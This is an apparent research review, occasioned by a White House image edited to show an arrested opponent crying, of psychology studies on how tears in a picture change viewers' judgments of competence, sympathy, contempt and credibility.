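None of these experiments told participants why the person was crying. *Tears do not influence competence in general, but only under specific circumstances* (Wrobel, Wagrowska, Zickfeld, van de Ven and colleagues, 2022) examined whether the reason matters, using answers from 7,007 people in 41 countries. Each participant saw four faces, with or without tears, and read a sentence or two about the situation, according to *Crying without a clear reason elicits perceptions of lower competence* (Ellwood, 2022). The situation was sad, neutral or happy, such as a reunion with a loved one after many years. The researchers had added the tears digitally to faces from a standard database, as someone altering a photo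 to discredit a person would.

Tears had no general effect on perceived competence in this much larger sample. They did lower it when people found the crying inappropriate, as they tended to when the situation was neutral. Seeming helpless also lowered perceived competence, while seeming honest raised it. Because tears make people look both more helpless and more honest, Wrobel and colleagues suggest that the two effects may cancel out.

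The joint experiments show a similar hidden effect. Tears made the sitters look sadder, and participants who saw more sadness rated them less competent. This link held even with 20 faces, when the overall effect was close to zero, so something else about the tears must have raised competence ratings slightly. These analyses are weaker evidence than the main results because the researchers controlled who saw tears, but not who found the person sad, helpless or honest. A participant who already thought someone incompetent might have been quicker to see helplessness.

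Sympathy followed a different pattern. *Tears evoke the intention to offer social support* (2021), the main analysis of the 41-country data, found that tears increased people's intentions to offer support most when the situation was neutral. Unexplained tears may therefore make viewers more willing to help a person but less impressed by them.

What viewers already know about a person may also matter. Van de Ven and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment in which participants read about someone who either teared up or stayed blank-faced at sad news, then imagined that person giving a good speech on children and poverty. Tears made no difference to how competent the speaker seemed. Van de Ven's team fairly objected that the good speech could have erased any bad impression. If so, that is encouraging for people whose work the public knows, because evidence of their ability may affect judgments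 more than a picture of them in tears.

### Crying at work

Crying seems most likely to damage a professional reputation when it happens at work, and several experiments suggest that it hurts men more than women. Fischer, Eagly and Oosterwijk (2013), in *The meaning of tears*, found that participants thought men who cried at work were more emotional and less competent than women who did. Participants judged men and women similarly when the crying was about a relationship. Their experiments did not include people who weren't crying, so they don't show how much crying hurt either group.

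Fradera (2016), in *Men*, an article for the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment by Daphna Motro and Aleksander Ellis in which 169 American adults watched a six-minute video of a grocery store manager receiving a bad performance review. The manager was either a man or a woman, and either cried or didn't. Viewers found the woman's crying no stranger than her composure. They found the man's crying odd, tended to rate the man who cried lower on competence and fitness to lead, and wrote him the most negative letters of recommendation.

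People had reason to doubt Pat apart from his tears, since he had been rude and often late, and sales had fallen. The experiment also apparently used only one actor of each sex, a weakness it shares with the early work on tears. The man who played Pat may simply have cried unconvincingly, or in a way that people disliked.

The portrait experiments provide only weak evidence that tears lower men's perceived competence more than women's. With 20 faces, tears lowered men's perceived competence by 0.14 and left women's unchanged, but this difference was not statistically significant. Across all the portrait experiments, the drop was 0.23 for men and 0.17 for women. Any extra penalty for men is probably small, except in settings where people expect them to stay composed.

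The occasion matters for women too. UC Davis' *Crying off Script in Workplace Can Ruin Women’s Careers* reports research by Kimberly Elsbach and Beth Bechky on how colleagues judge women who cry at work. The idea is that people have expectations about when crying is acceptable, and crying at other times can hurt a woman's career. This fits the finding that people are judged more harshly when their tears are unexplained.

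All these researchers asked participants about competence directly. In *A Prototype Analysis of Lay Conceptions of Workplace Criers*, Tan and Ito (2026) instead asked 163 full-time employees in Singapore to list whatever came to mind about people who cry at work. About 57% wrote something like "stressed", 24% "emotional" and 14% "weak", but fewer than 4% wrote "incompetent". Tan and Ito then asked 162 other employees whether particular traits were typical of people who cry at work, and 35% said yes to "incompetent". So very few people think of incompetence themselves, but many will agree that someone who cries is incompetent if a questionnaire raises the idea, and a hostile caption can raise it too.

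"Weak" was almost four times as common as "incompetent" in these lists, and losing a reputation for strength may be as bad for a lawyer or a politician as losing one for competence. Tan and Ito had no comparison group of calm employees, though, so their figures describe a stereotype and can't show how much tears change opinions of a particular person.

In an argument, staying calm seems to look better than crying. *Crying during a conflict damages your opponent's reputation* (Dolan, 2026) describes five experiments by Zihan Yang and Cory Clark with more than 3,000 American adults. In three of them, participants read about disputes in which someone cried, yelled or stayed calm. One of these, with 1,162 people, added computer-generated pictures of the characters. Participants judged the calm person most favourably on measures such as professionalism, the crying person less so and the yelling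 person worst. But they judged the opponent most harshly when the person cried. If this applies to pictures of arrests, adding tears to one may damage the agents' reputation as well as that of the person in handcuffs.

People who show no emotion are not always judged more favorably than those who do. In *The Surprising Power of Sadness in Workplace Conflict*, an undated working paper by Aungle, Zhang and colleagues, participants read about an analyst whose colleague had left them to do all the work. They rated an analyst who chose not to respond lower than one who expressed sadness or anger on agency (how capable of taking action the analyst seemed) and every other measure except likability. Saying nothing differs from responding calmly, which may explain why this result differs from Yang and Clark's. Viewers of a still photograph can't tell whether the person is staying silent or responding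 calmly.

### Fear, posture, pain and tiredness

An editor can also make someone look weak without adding tears. There is much less research on these other signs of weakness, and most of it measures dominance, meaning how forceful or powerful a person looks, rather than competence. People may well see someone as both timid and very good at their job.

In *Facial expressions of emotion influence interpersonal trait inferences*, Brian Knutson (1996) found that participants inferred low dominance from fearful and sad faces and high dominance from angry and happy ones. Tiedens's work on status suggests the same about sadness, though it had no neutral comparison. I know of no research on fear comparable to the joint project on tears, which used many faces, two versions of each and a direct measure of competence.

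People tend to blame a woman's emotions on her nature and a man's on his circumstances. Research described in *Face to face*, an article in the archive of the science journalist Sharon Begley, suggests that this tendency may extend to fear. Whether it harms women more than men has been tested less well for fear than for anger, and the evidence for anger is mixed.

A lowered head and slumped shoulders are part of the typical posture of shame. Landers and Sznycer (2022) argue in *The evolution of shame and its display* that shame evolved to limit the damage when discrediting information about a person gets out. A viewer who sees the posture may therefore conclude that there is something discrediting to know about the person, which would suit an editor who wants someone to look guilty. But Witkower and Tracy (2019) found in *A Facial-Action Imposter* that people looked more dominant when they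 tilted their heads down while looking straight ahead, because the angle makes the eyebrows look lowered and V-shaped, as in anger. An editor who lowers a person's head but leaves their eyes on the camera could accidentally make them look menacing.

Signs of pain appear to lower perceived competence, though the evidence comes from one small experiment. For *Impact of pain behaviors on evaluations of warmth and competence*, Claire Ashton-James and colleagues (2014) showed 56 people two clips of a figure exercising, reduced to moving dots so that only the movement was visible. One figure hesitated and held or rubbed parts of its body as if in pain. Participants thought that figure less competent and less warm than the other. Tears, by contrast, make people look warmer, so adding signs of pain to an image may harm impressions of a person more than adding tears. However, like the early studies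 of tears, this experiment is limited by its small number of figures.

The evidence on tiredness is better, and tiredness is the closest match to an edit that makes someone look frail. In *Eyelid-openness and mouth curvature influence perceived intelligence beyond attractiveness*, Sean Talamas and colleagues (2016) digitally changed how open people's eyes were and how their mouths curved. People looked more intelligent with wider eyes or a slightly upturned mouth. Photographs taken before and after a period of restricted sleep gave similar results. Viewers are much less likely to notice eyelids changed by a few pixels than streaming tears. But Talamas and colleagues measured first impressions of strangers, and drooping eyelids may not change opinions of a well-known person by the same amount.

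*Showing signs of stress could make us more likeable* (Schepke, 2022) reports that people who showed more nonverbal signs of stress came across as more likable. The researchers measured how much others liked these people, which leaves open how the same signs affect perceived competence.

### What to expect from tears on a calm professional's face

No experiment described here edited a photograph of a composed, named professional to show them sobbing and then measured how viewers judged their abilities. The following prediction is an extrapolation from the portraits.

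For tears alone, on an average face, the best guess is a drop in perceived competence of about 0.1 or less, as in the experiments with 20 faces. An edit like the White House's would probably cause a somewhat larger drop, partly because the portraits in these experiments looked sad even without tears. In the original second experiment, 66% of the people who saw a face without tears still thought the person was sad. Turning a calm face into a weeping one is a bigger change than adding tears to a sad one. Results for the two original faces hint that a bigger increase in sadness leads to a bigger drop in competence. Without tears, the man looked less sad than the woman. Adding tears increased his perceived sadness more than hers and lowered his perceived competence about twice as much in both experiments that used these faces. Two faces are too few to be sure, and the man may have lost more competence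 because he was a man.

The White House also added much more than tears. In *A Call for the Empirical Investigation of Tear Stimuli*, Krivan and Thomas (2020) note that people in some written scenarios reacted better to someone tearing up than to someone weeping, and that nobody had tested whether artificial tears change judgments of a person differently from real ones.

The caption could strengthen or weaken the effect. An arrest gives an obvious reason to cry, which should protect perceived competence, but handcuffs also make someone look helpless, which should lower it. A caption that hides the reason for crying, or makes it look trivial, would probably lower perceived competence more. So would a setting such as a courtroom or an office, especially if the person is a man. Viewers who know the person's work should be harder to influence.

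The average also matters less to a propagandist than to a psychologist, because a propagandist is editing one person and can generate a dozen weeping versions and post the most pathetic. The experiments with one or two faces, where tears lowered perceived competence by 0.3 to 0.6, are a poor guide to people in general, but they show how large the drop can be for some faces. For a particular professional, it could plausibly be anywhere from nothing to about 0.5, and neither the editor nor the person in the picture could know its size in advance.

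## Do tears bring sympathy or contempt?

In most experiments on tears, viewers want to comfort the crying person, though they may also think a little less of that person's abilities. But these viewers were judging strangers, whereas many people who see a hostile edit already dislike the person in it. Psychologists have also studied when people look down on someone who is suffering, or enjoy the sight, but they have rarely used crying faces.

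### The 41-country study

The best evidence for sympathy is *Tears evoke the intention to offer social support*, the main analysis of the 41-country data. A journal approved the plan before the team collected its data, except for one French sample collected early because of a misunderstanding, so the researchers had little room to choose whichever analysis looked best. Fifty-six laboratories collected 24,886 ratings from 7,007 participants.

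The 100 faces, half of them women's, had neutral expressions apart from the added tears. Each participant saw four people, two of them with tears. The situations were sad, happy or neutral, such as speaking at a mother's grave, accepting a marriage proposal or having a salad for lunch. The researchers paired faces and situations at random, so a tearful face could appear with the salad lunch.

Participants then rated, from 0 to 6, the extent to which they would be there if the person needed them, offer support, and express acceptance. The average of the three ratings measures their intention to support the person.

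| Situation | Without tears | With tears | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | 3.58 | 4.22 | 0.64 |
| Neutral | 2.91 | 3.72 | 0.81 |
| Happy | 3.05 | 3.66 | 0.61 |
| All | 3.17 | 3.88 | 0.71 |

The overall effect was *d* = 0.49, but it was 0.30 for the first picture each participant saw, which is a better estimate of the effect of a hostile edit seen on its own. The gap between criers and calm people widened with later pictures because participants became less generous towards the calm people, presumably after comparing them with the criers.

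Tears probably made the most difference in neutral situations because people saw little need to help someone calmly eating lunch. Participants also seem to have assumed that something bad had happened to people who cried for no obvious reason, since they judged them almost as helpless as people who cried in sad situations.

The team also measured reactions that might explain why tears bring support. Tears had by far their largest effect on how helpless, overwhelmed and sad the person seemed (*d* = 1.18 for the three combined). They also made the person seem warmer (0.51) and made participants feel closer to them (0.36). All three reactions were associated with more support, and helplessness accounted for the largest share. Participants' compassion rose from 2.08 to 3.49 and was also associated with support. Their own distress rose less, from 1.27 to 1.81, and had almost no association with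 support once the team controlled for compassion. People apparently wanted to relieve the crier's distress more than their own. But, as with the competence ratings, these associations don't show that seeming helpless or feeling compassion caused the support.

Tears raised support about equally for men and women, whether men or women were judging, and whether the person cried in public or in private. People who described themselves as more compassionate responded a little more strongly, but tears also raised support among the others.

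### Tears and outsiders

Tears had a smaller effect when participants saw the person as a member of their own group, the opposite of what the team expected. Participants rated from 0 to 6 how far the person belonged to one of their social groups, and each extra point reduced the effect of tears by 0.03 points, so tears added about 0.18 points more for a complete outsider than for a complete insider. The researchers suggest that participants were already willing to support calm insiders, so tears could add less.

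This is weak evidence that tears win over outsiders. The difference is tiny and was no longer statistically significant when the team analysed group membership separately from the other factors. Participants also answered the question after seeing the picture, so the tears may have influenced their answers. Group membership mattered much more, with each point adding 0.30 to the support intention. On these figures, a calm insider would receive over a point more support than a weeping outsider.

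An outsider in this sense is also not an opponent. A student in Oslo may feel little in common with a stranger from an American photograph collection, but has no quarrel with that person.

Tears raised support in all 41 countries, least in South Korea and most in the United Arab Emirates, where participants offered calm people unusually little. The effect was larger in richer countries, and national income explained 72% of the variation between countries. The team found this by searching 21 national characteristics in half the data and checking the promising ones in the other half. That is a sensible precaution, but many of the samples were students or volunteers from social media, and only two of the countries were African. The evidence that tears raise support is much stronger than the evidence for why the effect varies.

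Participants only said what they would do for an invented stranger, and some may have described what they thought a decent person should do. The edits were also milder than the White House's and had no hostile captions. The team cites an earlier experiment in which people who thought someone's crying was fake found that person less warm and felt less connected to them. A caption could easily make viewers suspect that the crying is fake.

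### Distress that raises money

Fundraising research can help show whether the sympathy people report leads them to give. In *The Face of Need* (2009), Deborah Small and Nicole Verrochi reported that people felt more sympathy and were more likely to give when the person in a charity appeal looked sad rather than happy or neutral. Viewers seemed to feel the sadness themselves, though less so when they stopped to think.

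Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used material from Tencent Charity, a Chinese donation platform, in *Do Tears Open Wallets?* In an experiment with 122 people, tearful faces drew larger intended donations than sad faces without tears. In another, with 161 people, tears helped more in appeals about an urgent need than in appeals about a recovery. The paper's five experiments were small, and several results barely reached or narrowly missed statistical significance.

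Researchers in the Netherlands studied reactions to refugees, whom many viewers regard as outsiders. In three online experiments, 2,647 people from a national panel saw refugees with or without tears. *The effects of refugees’ emotional tears on felt emotions and helping behaviors* (2024) reports that tears made the refugees seem sadder, which made viewers more compassionate and, in turn, more willing to help. In one study, this also led to larger donations to an organisation that supports refugees. This is some of the only evidence involving real money, but it concerns one route from tears to giving, through perceived sadness and compassion, which is weaker than showing that people who saw tears gave more overall.

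Researchers studying immigrants similarly concluded that tears made people more willing to console an immigrant or donate money. But the University of the Basque Country, where some of the researchers work, reports that the tears aroused anger as well as compassion. People may have been angry at the immigrant or at whoever had made him cry, and those would have opposite consequences for a person whose image was edited with hostile intent.

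Fundraisers can now use AI to generate images of suffering people. Arsenii Alenichev, a researcher at the Institute of Tropical Medicine in Antwerp, has collected more than 100 synthetic images from charity campaigns, according to Futurism's *Charities Using AI-Generated Photos of Starving Children to Raise Money*. He says the images appeal to charities because they are cheap and require no one's consent. *Why AI-generated 'poverty porn' fake images need to be stopped* (Benest, 2025) reports that he has also found many such pictures for sale, labelled as AI by the sellers. Most of the people shown never existed, so they have no reputations to damage, but Civil Society's *Rise in AI 'poverty porn' hurting charity sector, research warns* (2026) describes concerns that the images repeat stereotypes about poverty and race.

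Such pictures may not work well once people know they are AI-generated. Researchers at the University of East Anglia studied 171 AI-generated images from 17 organisations and more than 400 public comments on the campaigns. Of the comments, 141 were about authenticity and the ethics of AI, 122 were about the quality of the pictures, and only 80 were about the cause. Labels on 85% of the images did not prevent the criticism. The researchers counted comments, not donations, and people who object to AI are probably more likely to comment than people who give.

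After the earthquakes in Turkey and Syria in February 2023, the BBC reported that accounts asking for cryptocurrency had posted an AI-generated picture of a firefighter holding a child. A scammer who adds distress to a picture expects sympathy, while a propagandist who adds it to a picture of an opponent expects scorn. Both could be right, because they show their pictures to different people and describe the pictures differently.

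### Thinking less of a victim

In 1966 Melvin Lerner and Carolyn Simmons showed participants what seemed to be live video of a woman receiving painful electric shocks when she made mistakes in a learning task. She was acting. Participants who believed that her suffering would continue judged her character more harshly than those who believed it was over. Psychologists call this victim derogation. Lerner argued that people need to believe the world is fair, and that when an innocent person's suffering threatens this belief, they protect it by deciding that she wasn't such a good person.

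Dawtry, Callan and colleagues (2020), in *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos*, combined 55 experiments on the derogation of victims, with 5,947 participants, and found a small average effect (*d* = 0.15). Even that may be too high, because published experiments found larger effects than unpublished ones. If journals moderately favoured experiments that found derogation, the estimate would fall to 0.04.

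Dawtry and colleagues asked 60 people to rank ways of learning about someone's suffering by how upsetting they were. Experiments that used more upsetting methods, such as apparently live video, found more derogation than those that used written descriptions. But most of the upsetting experiments were old, and people in the 1960s may have been more willing to speak ill of victims.

The team ran two new experiments to find out which explanation was right. In the first, 561 people watched security-camera footage of a real robbery or assault or read a description of it. Those who watched the footage thought less of the victim when comparing the victim with themselves (*d* = 0.29), but not when rating the victim directly. In the second, 801 people watched or read about two men on a scooter attacking a man for his bag. The video lowered opinions of the victim by about 0.8 points on an 11-point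 scale, but had no such effect when participants learned that he was a drug dealer. This fits Lerner's theory, because a guilty man's suffering does not threaten people's belief in a fair world.

Among people who read the description, a couple of sentences saying that the victim dealt drugs lowered opinions of him by about 2.5 points, three times as much as the video did. If this holds for edited photographs, the caption on the White House's post may have done more harm than the tears.

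These experiments are otherwise an imperfect match, because most of them varied what happened to the victim, not the victim's expression. Only one of the 55 used still images, and it found a fairly large effect (0.57) but had just 90 participants. The experiments that did vary tears mostly found that people saw criers as warmer. A single picture of a stranger in tears is therefore unlikely by itself to make people think less of the stranger, though a video of someone sobbing while agents lead her away might.

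### Enjoying an opponent's distress

People sometimes enjoy another person's misfortune, a feeling known as schadenfreude. *Schadenfreude in the Digital Public Sphere* (2026) lists three sources of it: envy of someone better off, a belief that the person deserved it, and rivalry between groups. A hostile edit of a political opponent's image can draw on the last two, because its caption presents her distress as deserved and many viewers support the other side.

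The closest experiment involved unflattering news about politicians. Two weeks before the 2004 US presidential election, Combs, Powell and colleagues (2009), in *Politics, schadenfreude, and ingroup identification*, asked 45 students to react to a photograph of John Kerry, the Democratic candidate, in an unbecoming NASA suit, and to news that President Bush had fallen off his bicycle. On a scale from 0 to 11, Republicans' amusement at Kerry's picture averaged 5.9, compared with 3.4 for Democrats. Democrats' pleasure at Bush's fall averaged 5.3, compared with 2.1 for Republicans. Both differences are about one standard deviation, which is very large, but the estimates are imprecise because the sample was so small. Looking silly is also much milder than weeping, and students who laughed at a suit might have felt bad about laughing at tears.

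The students also read about weak job growth, which hurt everyone but helped Kerry's chances. Democrats were both more pleased by it than Republicans (3.8 versus 0.6) and more upset (6.7 versus 4.4). Sympathy and pleasure are therefore separate feelings, and an opponent who sees a crying picture may feel both. A study that asked only about sympathy would miss the pleasure.

Larger surveys suggest that many people approve of opponents' misfortunes when they think them deserved. In Scientific American's *How Schadenfreude Is Poisoning U.S. Politics*, the political scientist Steven Webster describes a survey in which over 35% of people who accept the scientific consensus on climate change agreed that those who reject it "get what they deserve" when a natural disaster strikes them. In follow-up questions, 54% said the same of people who caught COVID after defying health guidance, and 36% said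 it of supporters of business restrictions who lost their jobs because of them. Thinking that someone deserved a misfortune is not quite the same as enjoying it, but *Schadenfreude and Sympathy Following President Trump's COVID-19 Diagnosis* found a strong association between the two.

Few people admit to schadenfreude in general. In Verasight's *Most Americans take no pleasure in others' failures*, a 2025 survey of 1,000 people, 79% denied taking pleasure in others' failures and only 5% admitted it. Some who denied it were probably embarrassed, and others may not have been thinking of politicians. Questionnaires may also underestimate schadenfreude because people are poor at predicting their own feelings. *Schadenfreude is higher in real-life situations compared to hypothetical scenarios* found that people enjoyed a rival football team's real defeat more than an imagined one.

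Some hostile edits may be meant mainly to give supporters pleasure. The Harvard Gazette (2025), introducing an interview with the philosopher Susanna Siegel, describes schadenfreude as something partisans once hid and now use to strengthen support and group identity. On this view, an edit could succeed as long as supporters enjoyed it and shared it, even if no one believed it or changed their opinion of the person in it. This fits the White House's description of its picture as a meme. Ratings of competence or sympathy would not measure this kind of success, although the edit humiliates the person just as much.

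### Whose pain people take seriously

Sympathy also depends on whose face shows the distress. *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others' Pain* (Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz, 2012) reports four experiments in which Americans assumed that Black people feel less pain than White people. Black participants and nurses made the same assumption. In two more experiments, the researchers traced it to beliefs about status and hardship rather than race itself, as if people thought a harder life toughens a person.

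The bias also appears when people look at faces. *Racial biases, facial trustworthiness, and resting heart rate variability* reports that medical students were slower to recognise pain on Black faces than on White ones, judged it less intense and were less likely to offer treatment. According to *Race-based biases in psychological distress and treatment judgments*, people also tend to minimise Black people's grief and mental anguish, which are closer than physical pain to what added tears show.

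Chinese participants in *Race and gender biases in assessing pain intensity and medication needs* rated East Asian faces as being in less pain than other faces, and expected East Asians to be less willing to show pain. These biases are therefore not simply a preference for one's own group.

In the 41-country study, which used 20 faces each of White, Black, Asian, Hispanic and Turkish people, the average support participants offered differed by only about a tenth of a point between the groups of faces. This gives some reason for caution, but most participants lived outside the United States, and the main analysis did not compare the effect of tears between the groups. The evidence gives reason to suspect that American viewers would feel less sympathy for a Black woman shown sobbing than for a White woman with the same tears, but it doesn't show how much less.

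### What probably decides the reaction

The table lists the conditions that seem to favour each reaction. The evidence is much better for sympathy than for contempt, partly because psychologists who study tears have mostly asked about sympathy.

| | Sympathy more likely | Contempt or pleasure more likely | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person shown | A stranger, or someone from a group that viewers see as needy | A rival or political opponent | Strong for strangers; for opponents, surveys and a small study without tears |
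| Blame | Nothing suggests that the person is at fault | The caption says that they brought it on themselves | One large experiment on a robbery victim, plus surveys |
| Sincerity | The tears look real | The tears look put on | One earlier experiment |
| Medium | A written account | Video of someone being hurt | Two experiments with small effects; little on photographs |

The White House's picture met several of the conditions in the third column. It showed a political opponent, and the caption blamed her for what was happening. But it was a still photograph, and it reached many people who had never heard of Levy Armstrong and some who supported her. Most likely, strangers felt somewhat sorrier for her, her supporters felt sorrier still and were angry with the White House, and many White House supporters were amused. The average effect across all these viewers could be near zero even if most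 of them reacted strongly.

Nobody appears to have tested this directly. A direct test would show people a real photograph of a political figure, either calm or edited to add tears, with a neutral or hostile caption, and compare the reactions of the figure's opponents with those of people who have no opinion of the figure. It should measure amusement and contempt as well as sympathy, since viewers can feel all of them at once.

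Such an experiment would need about 1,400 people if tears raise support by 0.3 among people with no opinion, as they did for the first picture in the 41-country study, and not at all among opponents. That is about 350 people in each of four groups (calm or crying, opponents or not), enough to detect the difference 80% of the time. If tears moved opponents half as much as other people, the experiment would need about 5,600 people, which is still fewer than the 41-country team recruited. Each extra caption would add to the total.

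## Are people who cry more readily believed?

Tears fairly reliably make viewers more willing to support the person crying, but viewers can feel sorry for someone without believing her. Tears raise perceived credibility mainly when viewers know of a good reason to cry, as when a woman describes an assault. When viewers see no reason, or suspect that the person wants something, tears have little effect on credibility and may lower it slightly.

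### How honest criers seem

Participants in the 41-country study also rated how honest each person seemed. *The honesty behind tears* (Wróbel, Zickfeld and Ciesielski, 2025) found that tears raised these ratings by *d* = 0.28 on average, but the effect appeared only when the situation explained the tears. It was 0.58 in sad situations, 0.57 in happy ones and −0.04 in neutral ones, such as the salad lunch. (The overall figure is lower than the average of these three, presumably because the team calculated it differently.) Tears raised men's ratings somewhat more than women's, because participants thought calm men less honest than calm women.

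### Tears that might be an act

Wróbel and colleagues then ran two experiments to test whether people distrust tears when the crier has something to gain. They asked 250 people to recall times when someone had manipulated them with tears, or when they had done it themselves, and wrote ten short situations from the answers. In one, the person is trying to get a medical receptionist to let them jump the waiting list. Each situation also had an innocent version, which in this case has the person talking to the receptionist while waiting.

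In the first experiment, 1,893 people in Canada, Norway, Poland and South Africa each rated five faces, all with tears or all without. The faces came from a database of photographs of real people, digitally altered to look warmer or colder, and the researchers added the tears. Participants rated how honest, sincere and reliable each person seemed, from 1 to 7.

People who were trying to get something seemed less honest whether or not they cried. Tears lowered perceived honesty by 0.07 in manipulative situations and raised it by 0.08 in innocent ones, a difference that could easily be chance. In manipulative situations, however, participants found tearful expressions less authentic than dry-eyed ones (*d* = −0.17), and tears raised ratings of how manipulative the person seemed from 3.99 to 4.44. In innocent situations, tears raised that rating only from 3.40 to 3.58.

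The face made more difference than the situation. Tears raised perceived honesty by 0.17 for cold-looking faces and lowered it by 0.16 for warm-looking ones. Wróbel and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that people assume someone who looks cold must have a genuine reason to burst into tears. If they are right, an editor who adds tears to an image of a cold-looking opponent could make him look more honest.

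The paper also reports an overall effect of 0.17 for this experiment, although the effects for the two kinds of face average about zero. The 0.17 seems to be the effect of tears only for cold-looking faces in innocent situations. The statistical model allowed the effect of tears to vary with the face and the situation, and in such a model the coefficient for tears is their effect when the other variables equal zero. According to the paper, cold-looking faces were coded as −0.5 and warm-looking ones as 0.5, and the two kinds of situation were coded the same way, which would make the coefficient an average. But the published coefficients reproduce the results for each kind of face only if the codes were 0 and 1, with 0 standing for a cold-looking face and an innocent situation. The coefficient matches the effect for cold-looking faces in general only by coincidence.

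On that reading, the coefficients imply the following changes in perceived honesty, in points on the seven-point scale:

| | Innocent situation | Manipulative situation |
|---|---|---|
| Cold-looking face | +0.27 | +0.17 |
| Warm-looking face | −0.06 | −0.35 |

The four changes average 0.01 points, so tears had essentially no overall effect on perceived honesty in this experiment.

In the second experiment, 1,595 people in the UK each saw only one picture, as most people would see a hostile edit. The natural-looking portraits showed ten refugees, five women whom earlier raters had found especially warm and five men they had found especially cold. Tears raised perceived honesty by 0.11, which barely met the team's threshold for statistical significance. The effect was slightly larger for men than for women, but that difference could be chance. Again, people with something to gain seemed less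 honest (*d* = −0.35), and tears did not significantly change how honest they seemed. Across both experiments, the pooled effect of tears was −0.02.

These results are much weaker than the 0.28 from the 41-country data. One likely reason is that the new situations, such as talking to a receptionist or wanting to adopt a dog, gave people little cause to cry.

In both experiments, participants who reported more psychopathic traits, such as callousness, found the criers less honest. Wróbel and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people who judged someone's tears to be fake found that person less reliable and more manipulative, even when the tears were real. Viewers who notice that tears added by an editor look artificial might therefore blame the person in the picture for faking them.

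### The emotional victim effect

People believe rape complainants (people who say they were raped) more when they show distress than when they stay composed, which psychologists call the emotional victim effect. *A meta-analysis of the emotional victim effect for female adult rape complainants* (Nitschke, McKimmie and Vanman, 2019) combined 20 experiments with 3,128 participants, including police officers, judges, members of the public and mock jurors (volunteers acting as a jury). Distress raised the complainant's perceived credibility by a small to moderate amount, which conventionally means a *d* of roughly 0.2 to 0.5.

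The team also checked whether journals had published mainly results that were significant by chance. They used a p-curve analysis, which tests whether significant findings cluster suspiciously close to the cut-off for significance, and concluded that this bias probably doesn't explain the effect. The effect is therefore better supported than the early finding that tears make people look incompetent, which nearly disappeared when researchers used more faces.

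Nitschke and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on whether participants read about the complainant or watched her. They also found no difference between criminal justice professionals and prospective jurors, though 20 experiments are few for detecting such differences. Professionals' reactions matter because most cases never reach a jury. The University of Queensland's *Emotional rape victims seen as more believable* (2019) quotes Nitschke as saying only about 9% of rape allegations made to police in Australia, the United States and Europe go to trial.

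Most of these experiments varied the complainant's whole manner. *The Impact of Victim Demeanor on Jurors' Perceptions* (Jenkins, Sawaya and colleagues, 2023) varied only a drawing, which is closer to editing an expression. Participants read a summary of a civil trial about sexual harassment, with a drawing of the complainant either crying or not crying as she testified. They found her more credible when she cried, and how credible they found her was associated with the outcome they chose. If a drawing can have this effect, a realistic photograph probably can too.

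### Expectation or compassion

*Are sad children more believable?* (Rowsell and Colloff, 2021) gives two explanations of the effect. The first, expectancy violation theory, is that people have a fixed idea of how a victim behaves, and when a victim doesn't behave that way, they attribute it to her character and conclude that she is lying. The second is that a victim's distress arouses compassion, which makes people more inclined to believe her.

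Very hard crying can help tell the explanations apart, because it should arouse at least as much compassion as a few tears but may seem excessive. In a 2003 experiment that Rowsell and Colloff describe, 150 students read about a girl who testified about a sexual assault, and saw a courtroom drawing in which she was calm, teary or crying hysterically. They believed the teary girl most. Drawing her as hysterical led to no more guilty verdicts than drawing her as calm, which favours the expectation theory. This also suggests that an edit as strong as the White House's, with its gaping mouth, might add less to a person's credibility than a few tears would.

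The 41-country data are consistent with this. Unexplained tears made participants more willing to help but no more trusting, so compassion alone does not seem to produce belief.

Jurors' comments also fit the expectation theory. *Handle with care* (Chalmers, Leverick and Munro, 2022) describes an earlier study in which members of the public watched actors perform a short rape trial and then deliberated as jurors. When the complainant was calm, jurors were often puzzled and called her "cold" or "calculating". When she gave the same account in visible distress, most found her more credible, though some said she might just be a good actress.

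Expectations also affect how people judge those who are not complainants. In *Exploring the role of emotional demeanor in a preliminary investigation context* (Salerno-Ferraro and Schuller, 2025), 816 people across two experiments acted as investigators and read about a "person of interest" in a case. They found the person less credible and more suspicious if they reacted unexpectedly, and the second experiment suggested that this was particularly true of women. Keeping participants mentally busy did not change their judgments. People therefore don't seem to need much careful thought to notice a "wrong" reaction, and someone scrolling through a news feed could probably do it too.

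The evidence for compassion is weaker. In one of the experiments on children, participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about empathy for child victims found the child more credible. But more empathetic people may be more willing to believe children whatever the child's expression.

Both explanations could be partly right, but they have different implications for someone many viewers dislike. Her opponents may feel little compassion for her, so tears would not win them over that way, but they could still hold it against her if she looked calm.

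### Men and children

It is unclear how far the effect extends to men. Rowsell and Colloff cite studies that did not find it with male victims, and one that did not find it for other types of crime. More recently, in *Mock Juror Perceptions of a Male or Female Adult Rape Victim Crying* (Pals, Levi and colleagues, 2024), 240 people judged a rape case in which the complainant was a man or a woman and either cried or did not. Crying made participants more favourable to the complainant, and the complainant's gender made no significant difference. But with only about 60 people for each combination of crying and gender, the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference between men and women.

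Rowsell and Colloff found eight experiments on children's credibility, with 2,148 participants, most of them students. The cases included sexual assault, physical abuse and harassment by other children. In all four experiments that compared a sad or crying child mainly with a calm one, participants believed the sad child more. Three others, all Norwegian, also included an angry child and a cheerful one, and participants rated both as less credible than the sad child. But in two of these three, they rated the calm child as credible as the sad one, or nearly so.

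The evidence that a cheerful or angry child loses credibility is therefore more consistent than the evidence that a calm one does. The review also covered only published experiments, which may have made the effect look more reliable than it is.

In one of the eight experiments, researchers used photographs to show 354 students a child of 5 or 13 who looked slightly, moderately or very sad. The sadder participants thought the child was, the more they believed the child. This is the closest match to editing a child's expression, but the result is based on how sad the child seemed to participants, which the researchers could not assign at random.

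### Why demeanour is a poor guide to the truth

Chalmers and colleagues summarise research on lie detection that gives little reason to think honest people show more distress. If they did, the emotional victim effect would do less harm. Across 206 studies, people correctly told truths from lies 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of truths but only 48% of lies. Another review, of 120 samples of people, found that no aspect of body language reliably distinguished liars from people telling the truth, who looked away, fidgeted and shifted position just as often.

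Distress is a particularly poor guide to whether a rape complainant is telling the truth. People with post-traumatic stress disorder may suppress their emotions or feel detached when they have to relive an assault, so a complainant may look composed because of the assault. According to the University of Queensland, Nitschke says that many complainants do not become distressed when they give evidence.

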